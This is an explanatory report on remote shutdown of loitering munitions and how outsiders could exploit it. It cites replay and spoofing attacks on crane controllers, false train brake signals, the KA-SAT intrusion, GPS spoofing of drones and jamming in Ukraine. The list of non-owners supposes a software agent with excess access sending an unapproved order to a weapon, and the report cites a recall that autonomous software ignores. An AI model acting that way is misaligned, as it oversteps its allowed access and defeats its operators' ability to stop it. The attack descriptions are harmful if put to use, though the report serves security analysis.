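# Remote shutdown of autonomous weapons and the risk that outsiders exploit it

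## What is a remote stop, and who might misuse it?

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a warhead in its body. It flies to an area, circles until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target and explodes. Many models keep a radio connection to a ground station that lets an operator call off an attack that has already begun. A remote stop is any order sent from a distance that makes a weapon break off its attack, come back, shut down or destroy itself.

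The Harop, from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a typical case. IAI's sales brochure *HAROP* (2025) advertises nine hours of endurance and a remote human controller who can abort the attack. According to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article that IAI helped to prepare, the Harop has a 15 kg warhead and a two-way data link with a range of about 200 km.

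Suppose an army launches a munition of this type at a supply depot on the edge of a town. Two hours later, while the munition is still circling, the two governments announce a ceasefire, and the army wants to call off the strike. It can send a stop order because the munition has a receiver, but other people can transmit to that receiver too. The depot's defenders would have wanted to send the same order an hour earlier, and someone who wants the ceasefire to fail could try to block the army's order. If the munition had no receiver, none of these people could interfere by radio command, but the army could not call off the strike either.

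In this report, the owner is the state or armed force entitled to command the weapon. A non-owner is anyone else who can affect the weapon. The command link is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries orders to it.

### Why owners want a remote stop

Most munitions cannot be called off once fired, even if the operator learns something new about the target. The Switchblade, a small American loitering munition that a soldier launches from a tube, is an exception. A US Army official quoted by Gizmodo called the ability to wave off a target after launch unique "over almost all other weapons".

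One reason to want a remote stop is that machines malfunction. In August 1956, a Grumman F6F-5K drone flew out of control over Southern California. Interceptors fired rockets at it but failed to bring it down, and it eventually crashed in the desert.

Situations also change while a weapon is in the air. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Flick of a Switch* gives the example of a sniper on the roof of a building full of civilians. The soldier sends a Switchblade around the corner, sees on the video that the sniper has gone, and aborts. Loitering makes such changes more likely. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) points out that operators need not know the precise time and place of the attack when they launch.

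Civilians may enter the target area, sometimes in the last seconds before a strike. Children had run out to greet the driver of a car in Kabul before a US drone strike hit it in August 2021, the reporter Azmat Khan recounted in an interview carried by the South Dakota broadcaster SDPB (2022). An abort might not have come in time, but manufacturers promote the feature for such situations. According to a company announcement, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020), an operator of the larger Switchblade 600 who sees non-combatants near the target can break off, then attack the same target or another one later. The law of armed conflict also bears on such decisions.

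Commanders might also need a remote stop during a ceasefire. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine commanders trying to recall an autonomous unit as a situation de-escalates, but the unit's software treats the recall as contrary to its objective and carries on. That would be a failure of the weapon with no outsider involved, although an operator who gets no response to the order might struggle to distinguish it from outside interference.

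*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard's 2017 paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, raises another reason for a remote stop. The longer a weapon stays deployed, the more time an adversary has to find and exploit a flaw in it. Vignard asks whether an owner who learns of the flaw could repair the software remotely, recall the weapon or at least shut it down. In that situation the remote stop is a defence against outsiders, so removing it for fear of them creates a security risk of its own.

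### Autonomy and reachability

A weapon's autonomy is easy to confuse with its reachability. Autonomy is how much of the work of finding, choosing and attacking a target the software does after launch. Reachability is whether a person can still get an order to the weapon. Vignard quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross's working definition of autonomous weapons, which covers any system able to "select and attack targets without human intervention". That definition specifies how autonomous the weapon is but not whether a person can still reach it.

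Real systems fill all four combinations:

| | A person can reach it after launch | Nobody can reach it after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Software does little of the targeting | Harop, Switchblade 600 | Shahed-136, basic version |
| Software does much of the targeting | Mini Harpy, when it hunts radars | Harpy |

The Mini Harpy, a smaller IAI munition, has a camera and a sensor that homes in on radar emissions. The Aviationist reports that it can target a transmitting radar entirely by itself. The operator can still abort at any stage, after which the munition returns to its orbit for another run. IAI made the same claim in a statement that Janes reported, so both accounts come from the manufacturer.

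The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia produces as the Geran-2, has little autonomy and, in its basic version, no command link. Someone enters coordinates before launch and the drone flies to them. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) describes the baseline model as having no camera or seeker, and the Open Source Munitions Portal, an online reference on munitions, lists it as impossible to pilot remotely. This is partly because of distance. The Shahed flies 1,000 km or more, but in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *A portrait of a Shahed in the sky of Ukraine* (2022), the military expert Pavel Luzin puts the reach of a control channel without a satellite at about 150 km. Many Shaheds also fly most of the way without receiving navigation signals. They typically switch off their GPS receivers around take-off, according to Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British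 defence institute, cited in Bekhtaoui's *Why Iranian drones are hard to stop* (2026).

Newer versions are harder to place in the table. UNITED24 Media's *What Are Iranian Shahed Drones Capable Of* describes signs that some variants carry forward-facing cameras and modems for limited remote control near the target. luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* reports mobile-network antennas on nearly all the Geran-2s now observed, but what the connection can do is still partly unknown. It may only help the drone determine and report its position, in which case it is not a command link.

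The Harpy is highly autonomous, and no person is in contact with it after launch. Its crew programs it on the ground. It then flies to its assigned area, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library, and dives at a radar whose signal matches. According to The Aviationist, the attack aborts automatically if the radar stops transmitting. The radar's crew can therefore stop a Harpy by switching off the radar, a method its owner doesn't have. Bode and Watts caution that it is unclear whether anyone has fielded systems of this kind in their autonomous mode.

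Here, a remotely controllable weapon is one that a person can steer or stop after launch, whether or not software handles everything else. The Mini Harpy counts as one even when it hunts radars on its own. A fully autonomous weapon, such as the Harpy, selects and attacks targets after launch with no command link to a person. The basic Shahed is neither, since it doesn't select targets and nobody can steer or stop it after launch. A weapon with last-mile autonomy uses software to complete an attack on a target a person has chosen, even if the command link drops.

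An operator may also be able to reach a weapon for only part of its flight. Novaya Gazeta Europe gives the Harop a flight range of up to 1,000 km, while The Aviationist reports that its data link reaches 200 km. Operators' attention is limited too, since someone with several Harops in the air searches and attacks with one and only monitors the others. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertise most existing models with a two-way link and an abort function. They also argue that automation in targeting may leave human control "more nominal than meaningful", and that there is too little public information to establish how good the control is in practice. An advertised abort function is therefore evidence that the link exists, but only weak evidence that an operator will use it in time.

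### What each kind of stop leaves behind

An abort ends only the attack. The munition over the depot pulls out of its dive and goes back to circling, still armed and available for another target until its nine hours run out. The owner loses least with this kind of stop, because a further order can undo it.

A recall brings the weapon home only if it can land. IAI's Rotem, a quadcopter munition that fits in a soldier's backpack, can return to its operator, who can then recover it safely and use it again. The Harop probably can't, since The Aviationist reports that IAI left out landing gear and parachutes because they would have added weight, cost and complexity. The War Zone's *Meet Israel’s ‘Suicide Squad’ of Self-Sacrificing Drones* instead says that an owner could equip the Harop to return for reuse. The Aviationist's account is safer to rely on because it had IAI's help and gives an engineering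 reason. If that account is right, the army in the example can keep its munition away from the depot but can't bring it home. Before the fuel runs out, the munition has to come down somewhere with its explosive aboard, or blow up.

Disabling shuts the weapon down, for example by stopping the engine or preventing the warhead from arming. This can leave explosive and electronics on the ground for whoever gets there first to take. The problem is greater with larger aircraft. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, reports that a crew remotely flew a Reaper, a big reusable armed drone, for nearly ten minutes without power before a forced landing, and that US forces then destroyed it. The Reaper had lost power and had not received a stop order, but an order that cut the engine could leave its owner with the same kind of wreck.

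Self-destruction leaves fragments and much less to capture. The Israeli Delilah, which has no recovery option, destroys itself when its operator aborts the mission. No later order can undo this, and the weapon explodes wherever it is at the time, which could endanger people below if it is over a town.

### Forged stops, blocked stops and takeovers

A forged stop is a stop order that someone other than the owner sends and the weapon carries out. It usually involves spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The defence is authentication, which means proving that an order comes from someone entitled to give it and that nobody has altered it. A forged stop lets the attacker halt a strike but not choose a new target. The owner's loss depends on the kind of stop. A forged abort may delay the army by only a few minutes, if the operator notices and sends the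 munition in again. If the attacker forges a self-destruct order, the army loses the munition. If the attacker forges a disabling order, the depot's defenders may capture the munition more or less whole.

A blocked stop is a genuine order from the owner that a non-owner keeps from reaching the weapon. The obvious method is jamming, which drowns the signal in noise so that the receiver cannot read it. Because blocking the order may let the strike go ahead, the people under attack are unlikely to do it deliberately. A deliberate blocker is more likely to be a third party, such as a faction that wants the ceasefire to collapse or wants the world to see the owner kill civilians. Defenders could also block the order by mistake if they jam the link to disrupt the attack. Whether the strike then goes ahead depends largely on the munition's lost-link behaviour, which is what it is programmed to do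 when the command link goes silent. If it carries on, the owner has to answer for a strike that it tried to call off.

In a takeover, someone other than the owner can steer or retarget the weapon as well as stop it. The attacker gains a working weapon, and the owner may get the blame for whatever it hits. Vignard describes a scenario in which an adversary turns an autonomous weapon on critical infrastructure, on civilians or on the forces that deployed it. The owner might then ground the whole class of weapon while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an attack. What an intruder can do through the command link depends on which orders the weapon accepts over it. The Harop's link carries target selection as well as the abort command, so an intruder with full control of it could also choose targets. Vignard also discusses hidden access in the software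 and deception of the sensors, neither of which needs a command link.

### Who the non-owners are

A non-owner is anyone who lacks the authority to order a stop, even a member of the owner's own forces. Non-owners differ in how they can gain access to a weapon and what they would want from it.

- Enemy forces have the plainest motive, which is to make the attack fail, and the specialist staff and equipment to try. They are often close to the weapon when it matters, since it is flying at them.
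- Insurgents may hold a piece of the owner's own system. Small munitions travel with small units: soldiers control IAI's Green Dragon from a tablet-sized panel, and a single soldier can carry the Rotem. An army can lose such equipment in a skirmish. The group that picks it up may want a weapon, a propaganda success or simply protection from the next strike.
- Criminals want money, from extortion or from selling access. Vignard noted in 2017 that a robust market for software exploits already existed, so a gang would not have to discover a flaw itself in order to profit from one.
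- Insiders include operators, technicians and programmers who act out of grievance, conviction, greed or fear. They are awkward for any defence that rests on authentication, because their credentials may be genuine.
- Suppliers and network operators have access as part of their ordinary business, through components, updates or the network that carries the orders, and a supplier may have commercial or political reasons to refuse service. Vignard treats every commercially developed component as a potential vulnerability, whether through a deliberate backdoor or an honest error.
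- Software agents are programs that carry out tasks across computer systems with little supervision. One might reach a weapon's control system and send an order that nobody entitled to command the weapon had approved. It would need no hostile motive, only a badly specified task and more access than its operators meant to give it.

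## How can an outsider turn a safety stop into a weapon?

Armed forces publish little about how their weapons check a stop order, so most of the public evidence on abused stops comes from civil machines. Cranes, trains and robots can also have a remote emergency stop, or e-stop, which is meant to protect people from the machine. An outsider who can trigger it at will can shut the machine down when stopping it would do the most harm.

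### Why designers leave stop functions open

An engineer who designs an emergency stop worries most that it will fail when needed. When a crane's load swings towards a worker, the stop has to take effect at once, no matter who presses the button or what the crane is doing. Checking who pressed the button adds ways for a genuine stop to fail, such as a forgotten passcode or a missing identity card. A false stop usually wastes a few minutes of work, while a failed one can kill someone, so a designer thinking only of accidents will make the stop easy to trigger.

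An attacker can send false stops deliberately and repeatedly, whereas this reasoning assumes they are rare and harmless. Shah (2019), in *Security Landscape for Robotics*, argues that building safety mechanisms in software raises a machine's security requirements. Shah gives the hypothetical example of a manufacturer that attacks the emergency stop on a competitor's robots and interrupts the competitor's entire production.

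In many real products, the stop is open to outsiders simply because nobody protected any of the commands. In *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) reviewed the documentation of 17 makers of radio controllers for cranes and other heavy machinery, and products from seven of them. The team, from the security company Trend Micro, found that the emergency stop got no special treatment despite its importance. The controllers sent it with the same encoding and power as any other button press.

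The stop on these machines is therefore no easier to forge than a movement command. Unlike a movement command, it makes the receiver cut power to the load immediately. Strict regulations and certifications cover this function, so an outsider who gets a false stop accepted is using the part of the machine that the manufacturer took most care to make reliable.

### Where an outsider can get in

The signal is the most exposed point. Someone within radio range may be able to forge an order, alter a genuine one in transit, or record a genuine one and send it again later. This last attack, called a replay, works even if the attacker doesn't know how the message is built. A receiver that checks only whether an order looks right will accept the copy.

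The operator's station is harder to reach, but an intruder there can send orders that are genuine in every technical respect. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, excluded such attacks from their study of robotic surgery because they expected hospitals to monitor physical access strictly. An army can't count on such monitoring when soldiers carry the control panels into combat.

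A management and update system usually sits behind the station. It configures the machines, loads their software and enrols new controllers. An intruder in this system might change how a machine responds to a stop command, or remove the stop function altogether. One system may serve thousands of machines, so a single intrusion can affect all of them.

A machine recognises its controller by a stored key, which is a secret number. Anyone who copies the key can pass for the owner, and if a manufacturer puts the same key in every unit, one stolen unit exposes the rest. Some industrial controllers don't keep the number secret. Andersson and colleagues found pairing codes, which tie a transmitter to its receiver, printed on the outside of the equipment. The manufacturers meant the codes to prevent interference between neighbouring machines, but one told customers that its code would also keep out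 messages from other radio equipment. The researchers' attacks still worked on that product.

### Cranes that start again after a stop

The Trend Micro team drove around an area of 10 km radius and found more than a dozen construction sites that used radio controllers, eight of which let them run tests. They also tested at factories and transport businesses, and they moved full-sized cranes. All seven controllers they tested accepted replayed commands. Most car keys and garage-door openers resist this attack because their code changes with each press, so an old recording won't work. One of the industrial manufacturers also included a changing code, but its receiver didn't check it.

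Andersson and colleagues list abuse of the emergency stop as one of five classes of attack and rate it as easy. An attacker with a recording of one stop command can replay it indefinitely, which keeps the machine off or makes it look broken. The operator might call a mechanic before suspecting an attack. A replay also leaves no trace that would help an investigator identify the sender.

More importantly for weapons, the team could in every case switch the machine back on after the operator had issued an emergency stop. On a loitering munition, the same weakness would let an outsider cancel the owner's abort while the munition was still circling with its warhead armed. The team also found one product that an attacker could pair with a hostile transmitter. The receiver would then ignore the real operator's commands, including the emergency stop, until someone restored the original pairing by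 hand. The manufacturer had shipped the team's units with this pairing feature switched off, so the danger depended on how the customer configured them.

Some manufacturers have issued software updates, but installing one usually means climbing to the receiver on top of the machine and connecting a cable. The researchers describe a factory crane that was fitted with a radio controller in 2012 and that nobody had touched since.

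### A surgical robot that cannot reset

The Raven II is a two-armed research robot that a surgeon can operate from a console over a network. Its software halts the whole system if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. This protects the patient, people nearby and the robot.

Bonaci and colleagues, at the University of Washington, connected an attacking computer to the network between the console and the robot. They sent one false movement command that exceeded the limits, and the robot stopped. By repeating the command, they could keep the robot from resetting properly, which would make an operation impossible. The robot's own safety check triggered the stop without a forged stop order, so protecting the stop command alone would not have prevented the attack. They recommend that any robot operated over a public network authenticate every message it receives.

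The wider study used twenty engineering students, who moved rubber blocks across a pegboard in a simplified version of a standard surgical exercise. When the researchers delayed the commands, the task took about five times as long on average, although the published times cover only three participants. When they altered the commands, participants usually noticed and adapted within a second and a half, but sometimes set off the emergency stop themselves to avoid unwanted movements. An outsider who cannot forge a stop command may therefore be able to make the operator send a real one by tampering with other commands.

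The Raven II was an easy target because it accepted valid commands from any source. Bonaci and colleagues attributed this to a development oversight that would be simple to correct, so the experiment is weak evidence about the security of finished products. It is better evidence of a design conflict. Any machine that stops itself under certain conditions gives an attacker a reason to create those conditions.

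### Trains in Poland

Polish trains have a function called radio-stop, which applies the emergency brake when they receive a particular radio signal. The signal carries no proof of who sent it. This openness is useful because a driver who sees an obstruction can stop every nearby train without first working out which ones are in danger.

In August 2023, someone used the radio-stop function to stop more than 20 trains around the north-western city of Szczecin at about 23:30. Traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. On 27 August, false signals stopped four passenger trains and three freight trains on a line in the east. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reported that two days later they stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions, with an average delay of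 seven minutes, or about three hours in total. The railway operator, quoted in *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*, said that radio-stop is separate from the system that controls traffic and that passengers were never in danger.

Finding the senders was harder than restarting the trains. Police arrested two men in Białystok on the Sunday, and prosecutors accused them of sending the signal three times that morning, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). One of the men was reportedly a police officer. Two hours after the arrests, another false signal stopped trains in the south-west. Stanisław Żaryn, a senior official responsible for Poland's special services, told TVN24 for its *Investigation into series of train stoppages* that this could point to "a wider and coordinated practice".

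Railway staff had heard the Russian national anthem on their radios, and The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* reports Żaryn's allegation that the sabotage was in support of Russia. A leading cybersecurity website thought a prank more likely. This evidence doesn't establish either explanation. Once the news was out, copycats could have joined in, and the brakes would have responded to their signals in the same way.

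### A twenty-year-old flaw in American freight trains

Long American freight trains carry a device on the last wagon that reports brake pressure to the locomotive by radio. It can also apply the brakes from the rear when it receives a radio order. The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes a flaw in this radio link in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, a warning first published on 10 July 2025. The flaw, CVE-2025-1727, affects every version of the link. The devices use a checksum, a number that helps a receiver detect transmission errors but does not prove who sent a message, so an attacker could send false brake orders and bring the train to a sudden halt. CISA also warned that such orders might cause the brakes to fail.

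Experts disagree about how dangerous this is. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers whom CISA credits, claims that someone with equipment costing under $500 could take over a train's brake controller from far away, or even shut down the national railway system. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told SecurityWeek (*Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*) that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment. He concluded that widespread attacks would be hard without many people across the country. His argument is a good reason to doubt that an attacker could shut down the national system, but a weaker reason to doubt an attack on one train. CISA knew of no real attack using the flaw when it last revised the warning in September 2025.

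Smith found the flaw in 2012 and later learned that someone had reported it as early as 2005 to the Association of American Railroads, which maintains the standard. According to Smith, the association wanted real-world rather than laboratory proof, which was difficult to provide without endangering a train. Eric Reuter, the other researcher, found the flaw independently and presented it at a security conference in 2018. The warning appeared only after Smith submitted his findings again in 2024.

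The association has since chosen a new radio standard. Its supplier Ondas announced the choice in April 2025 in a release carried by GuruFocus, *Association of American Railroads Selects dot16 Protocol Pioneered by Ondas Networks* (2025), and expected upgrades to begin in 2026. About 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the rear of trains need the upgrade. *U.S. Rail Systems at Risk After Industry Ignored Decades-Old Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2025), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD, gives 2027 as the earliest start. It also cites Smith's estimate that full replacement could take more than five years and cost over $7 billion.

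*Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability* (Stephens, 2025) reports that the association's spokeswoman promised continued work on the next generation of devices but gave no date. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, has told customers that it currently plans no software fix for existing devices because the weakness is in the shared protocol. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report that railroads have started installing replacements.

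Repairs can be faster when a manufacturer can fix the fault in its own software. The Trucker's *NMFTA research finds Bendix EC80 safety recalls also address critical cybersecurity vulnerabilities* describes several recalls of a controller used in heavy trucks. An American trucking association confirmed in 2026 that the recalls' new software also closed flaws that attackers could exploit wirelessly. Its researcher complained that nobody had told truck operators about the security fixes, so they could not judge how urgent the update was.

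### Disabling a whole fleet at once

A forged radio signal reaches only the machines within range, but an intruder in the system that manages the machines can reach many more at once. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled modems across Europe on KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat reported in March 2022 that the intruders had entered through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that operators used to manage the modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at the same time. The commands overwrote essential data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

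Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. The satellite was undamaged, but Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems to restore connections. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity under automatic control. The European Union, Britain and the United States later blamed Russia. Stronger encryption of the satellite signal would not have prevented the attack, because the modems received the commands through the proper channel.

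In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The flaws were in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi, which relied on the same keys in all the affected robots. A nearby attacker could take complete control of a robot's main computer, not just stop the robot. Makris and Finisterre also warned that a compromised robot could infect others within Bluetooth range without further human help. Unitree responded that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them.

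### What carries over to weapons

Armed forces usually encrypt their command links, so the simplest of these attacks should fail against a modern military weapon. The cranes and trains acted on any message in the right format, but a weapon that authenticates each order would reject a forged one. Encryption hides what an order contains, but on its own it does not necessarily stop an outsider from recording the scrambled message and sending it again. Attacks on military drones show that some forces have not taken even basic precautions.

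An attacker also has less time to study a munition in use. A crane stands in the same place for years, and anyone can listen to its controller from the street, whereas a loitering munition may transmit for a few hours and then explode. But Andersson and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy a copy of the equipment and take as long as they need to examine it. In a war, the enemy can study captured munitions and consoles instead.

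The attack on KA-SAT is the most worrying precedent for weapons, because it did not depend on breaking the radio link. Munitions are in storage most of the time and may never connect to a network there, so they are harder to reach than modems that are always online. But someone still has to load their software, keys and target data before launch. An intruder in the system used to load them could tamper with many weapons without sending them a signal in flight.

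A weakness like the Raven II's could remain even if the command link is encrypted. Suppose an owner programs a munition to destroy itself if it leaves a permitted area. An outsider might trigger the self-destruction by feeding the munition's navigation receiver a false position, without accessing the command link.

False stops could do far more harm in war than they did on the Polish railways. A stopped train can usually move again within minutes, but a munition that destroys itself can't be used again. The owner might also struggle to fix the weakness. American railroads kept running trains with a known flaw because they could not replace 70,000 devices quickly. An army that discovers a similar flaw in its stockpile during a war would have to choose between using weapons that the enemy may be able to stop and fighting without them.

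## What have outsiders done to military drones?

Most accounts of attacks on military drones come from an interested party, either the force that lost the drone or the force that says it took it. Here, a case is established if the owner has admitted it or physical evidence confirms it. It is a claim if it rests only on one side's word, and disputed if the owner or independent experts contradict that claim.

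### Watching a Predator's video

In December 2008 (the date given in IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, 2009), US forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from Predators, the large armed drones that the United States used for surveillance and air strikes. The public learned of this a year later, when Gorman, Dreazen and Cole reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009) that militants had been picking up the drones' live video with ordinary $26 software. They could do so because some of the aircraft sent their video over an unprotected link.

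US officials confirmed that insurgents had intercepted drone video feeds, but accounts differ on where this happened. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that they had evidence of interception only in Iraq, whereas Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* says that it also happened in Afghanistan. In the second article, a senior defence official said there was no evidence that militants had jammed the aircraft or taken control of them. By then the military had encrypted the video links in key areas and was working on the rest.

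The militants could watch the video but not interfere with the aircraft, because receiving what a Predator sends to its operator gives no control over the orders the operator sends back. The video could still have helped them notice that a drone was following them and get away before it fired.

### Iran and the RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth surveillance drone. The aircraft had only minor damage to its underside. How Iran captured it is disputed.

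An anonymous Iranian engineer gave his country's account to The Christian Science Monitor. He said Iranian specialists first jammed the link between the drone and its American operators, which made the drone switch to autopilot. "This is where the bird loses its brain," he said, in a passage that The Diplomat's *Did Iran Hack U.S. Drone?* (2011) quotes. The specialists then sent false satellite-navigation signals, which made the autopilot land the drone in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. On this account, Iran captured the drone without forging any commands from its operators.

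The US military blamed the loss of the drone on a malfunction, according to Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane*. A senior official quoted in Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack?* called Iran's claim to have hacked it "ludicrous". These denials alone are weak evidence, because the United States had as much reason to hide a vulnerability as Iran had to claim it had exploited one.

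The doubts of outside experts carry more weight. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, several said Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles, and probably many more. One hurdle, according to *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012), is that the drone should have been navigating by encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed these signals, if the drone's software then switched to the unencrypted civilian ones. Nobody outside the programme knows whether the software did so. WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), which drew on an interview with Humphreys, concluded that the hijacking was not implausible but would have been much harder than Iran suggested.

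The light damage fits a controlled landing better than a crash from altitude, but a drone that lost its link through a fault might also have landed gently on autopilot. Neither government appears to have published evidence showing which happened, so the RQ-170 is not a proven case of takeover.

### The Texas experiment

The RQ-170 affair led Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys of the University of Texas to ask how hard it would be to deceive a drone that navigates by civilian GPS. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, they tried it at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Their target was the university's own Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about 1.5 m long, similar to those that police forces used. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* gives its price as $80,000.

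The drone hovered about 18 m above the sand while the team transmitted false GPS signals from a hilltop some 620 m away. The drone's receiver accepted the signals, and when they indicated that it was climbing, the autopilot compensated by descending towards the ground. A safety pilot stood ready to prevent a crash. In the tests at White Sands and at the university, the team showed that it could move the drone in all three dimensions for short periods. The team later published the research as *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) in the Journal of Field Robotics.

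The experiment showed that outsiders can move a drone without access to its command link. But it did not involve military GPS or show that Iran's story was true. The researchers also knew exactly where their target was. Anyone steering a drone this way would need to track its true position to within a few metres, in real time, and predict how its autopilot would react.

Shepard and colleagues concluded that making a drone crash by this method is not difficult, but controlling it precisely is. It is therefore much easier for an outsider to prevent an attack than to redirect it. Even so, they considered a sophisticated spoofer orders of magnitude harder to build than a jammer. They estimated in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build such a spoofer from scratch with a year's work.

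### Jamming in Ukraine

Jamming is by far the best-documented attack on military drones, but the loss totals are unreliable. In 2023, the Royal United Services Institute estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month from all causes, including Russian interference. That August, Yuri Shchyhol, then head of Ukraine's state communications service, put losses at 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, or roughly 1,300 a month. Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) compares the two figures but leaves open whether the institute overstated the losses or Ukraine played them down. The figures may also differ because Shchyhol's covered only reconnaissance drones.

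The most useful figures come from a single team. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian unit in the Donbas. It flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that an operator steers into a target through video goggles. He kept his own statistics:

| Outcome or cause of failure | Share of the team's sorties |
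|---|---|
| Drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Ukrainian jamming, without warning, brought it down | about 3% |
| Interference from another drone, friendly or hostile | at least 3% |

Enemy jamming thus caused more than half of the failures. Commanders sometimes raised the number by ordering flights when they were almost certain Russian jammers were active. But the 31 per cent excludes missions the team refused to fly because of interference. When Jajcay included every mission the team had to decline, whether for interference, weather or faults, the success rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. These drones used cheap, unencrypted analogue radios, so they were among the easiest to jam. He expected munitions such as the Switchblade to resist jamming better.

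No public count of jamming losses along the whole front appears to exist for 2025 or 2026. In Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025), a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist said that few units keep detailed records even of their jamming equipment. But most drones were probably still exposed to jamming. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, made up no more than 15 per cent of those on the front line.

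Cases from 2026 show that jamming still works. Lrytas' *Naujųjų technologijų galia* (2026) describes a video in which a Ukrainian border guard aims a jamming gun at a Russian Molniya attack drone. Within moments the drone becomes unstable, falls and explodes. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says that Ukraine also installed antennas and other equipment at hundreds of sites across Kyiv to cut the radio links of jet-powered Shaheds that operators were steering from Russia. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Flash reveals details of special operation to protect Kyiv*, he claims that this forced Russia to pause and upgrade the drones. No independent figures support the claim, but it makes sense, because Russia made the Shahed vulnerable to this jamming when it added a command link.

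For most radio-controlled FPV drones, losing the link ends the attack. A defender who breaks the link gets the same result as one who forges a stop order, which is one reason armies have little need to forge them. Breaking the link doesn't stop a weapon that can finish its attack alone. Jajcay mentions a crude version of this, in which operators who expected to lose the signal near the ground would climb, point the drone at the target and let momentum carry it in, leaving nobody able to call it off in the last seconds.

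### Ukrainian drones that landed in NATO countries

Over two days in March 2026, Ukrainian drones heading for Russian Baltic ports came down in three NATO countries. One crashed in Lithuania, one exploded in south-eastern Latvia, and one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt in Estonia and that the plant kept running. Such intrusions had been rare, and the first into Estonia was in August 2025, according to *Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), a paper from the Polish research institute OSW.

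More drones came down, some in Finland at the end of March and one near an oil depot in Latvia in May. On 19 May, a NATO fighter shot one down over Estonia, whose military told the German broadcaster DW that Russia had been jamming and spoofing satellite navigation at the time. UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами* summarises reporting by The Times that at least about ten drones might have gone astray through electronic interference between March and August, and mentions no casualties. Ukraine had launched hundreds of drones towards north-western Russia, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, so only a small share strayed.

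The drones did crash, and Russian interference probably caused many of the crashes. Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia’s electronic warfare sent it there* reports that Latvia has officially blamed Russian interference for at least one intrusion. But some of the targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, and a small navigation error can grow into a large one over that distance even without interference.

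Sources disagree about whether Russia means to send the drones into NATO territory. In The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026), a spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry said Moscow does it "on purpose". Military Times considered it equally possible that the drones strayed as a by-product of Russia protecting its own ports, and Western officials at that stage called the incidents accidents. A by-product seems the simpler explanation, because false signals that cover a whole area can throw drones off course in many directions, and the Texas experiment suggests that guiding one to a chosen place is far harder. Russia could still have noticed the political effect and decided to encourage it.

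That effect fell mainly on Ukraine and its allies. Kyiv apologised to Finland and Latvia, and Estonian ministers publicly told Ukraine to control its drones better. In Latvia, the incident at the oil depot set off a political crisis in which the prime minister resigned. A former senior official in Latvia's defence ministry told The Times that it can take several days to work out who was responsible. During that time, the owner takes the blame for a weapon that an outsider may have diverted.

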